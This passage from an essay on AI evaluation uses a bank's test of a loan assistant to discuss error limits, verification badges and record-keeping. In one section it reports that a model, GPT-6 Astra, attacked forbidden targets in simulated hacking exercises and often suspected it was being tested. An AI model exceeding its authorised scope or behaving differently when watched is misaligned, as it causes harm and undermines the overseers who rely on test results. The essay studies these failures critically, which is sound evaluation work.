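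The bank can submit some of its test questions through ordinary customer accounts over several weeks and compare how the assistant handles them. Material errors are too rare for a small comparison to reveal much, so the bank should compare a more frequent behaviour, such as consulting the price list. If the assistant did this for 95% of the questions in the test but only 70% of the same questions from customer accounts, the test result would not describe the service customers receive.

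### Does verification give weak tests false authority?

Critics of formal verification worry that signatures and timestamps make a weak test look more convincing. A result for GPT-6 Astra shows how this could happen. The test gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. OpenAI announced at the launch that Astra had gone beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

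The system card is more cautious than the announcement, noting that the test covered only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. In a test by UK AISI, also in the card, Astra attacked forbidden targets in 60 of 499 simulated exercises when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that these exercises were simulations, so it might behave differently on real systems. Still, even if an auditor had watched the first test and signed every transcript, readers would have learned nothing about the second from the label "0%, independently verified".

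Outsiders can find such weaknesses only if they have a complete record. Kouremetis could tell honest solutions from cheating because the traces existed. The system card's dated list of changes shows that OpenAI expanded its warnings about the alignment tests six days after publication and later corrected health scores that came from a faulty configuration. Without that list, a reader who noticed that a number had changed could not have known why.

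Keeping records doesn't make a weak test stronger, but it makes the test's faults easier to find. The records help only if someone competent reads them, and confidential records help only those with access. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" and propose a body to inspect the auditors. A simpler precaution is to publish the test conditions with every score. A "verified" badge should appear in a developer's advertising only with a description of what the evaluator tested.

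### The bank's decision

After the original test and the reviewer's re-run, the evidence on the loan assistant supports this sentence:

> This version of the assistant was asked 500 questions drawn at random from last quarter's customer messages, each without follow-ups. It gave 6 materially wrong answers under rubric 1.0, and 13 when a reviewer repeated the questions.

The result does not support the claim that fewer than 2% of the assistant's answers are materially wrong. The plan used rule B, which allowed at most 4 errors, so the assistant failed the first test as well as the re-run. The bank should not approve the assistant to answer customers directly.

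The bank can approve a restricted use in which the assistant drafts replies but cannot submit applications, and staff check every fee and interest rate before sending a reply. At the measured rates, roughly one draft in 40 to 80 would contain a material error, which is rare enough that staff could stop checking carefully. The bank should occasionally insert a draft with a known mistake to see whether anyone catches it.

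This period also provides the conversations that the first test lacked. Once the developer has corrected the assistant and provided the hash of the new manifest, the bank can draw 2,000 new conversations and have the evaluator score one randomly chosen answer from each. Scoring only one answer avoids counting a mistake several times when the assistant repeats it within a conversation. Under rule B, the assistant passes with at most 29 errors. Before the test, the bank should also set a limit for needless referrals and another for especially costly errors, and the evaluator should report the two separately.

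Across the two runs, the assistant made errors on 15 different questions. If 11 of them concerned early repayment, the developer may suggest a quicker route, in which the bank sends that topic to staff and lets the assistant answer the rest. That may be a good restriction, but the bank would be choosing it after seeing where the errors fell, so it would need new answers to show that the restriction works. It could get them by testing the assistant on 500 new questions about the remaining topics. If the true error rate on those topics is 0.5%, the assistant has about an 89% chance of passing by making no more than 4 errors.

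The launch team may argue that an error rate of 2.6% is tolerable. The bank can raise its limit for the next test if its risk officers agree, but the current result remains a fail.
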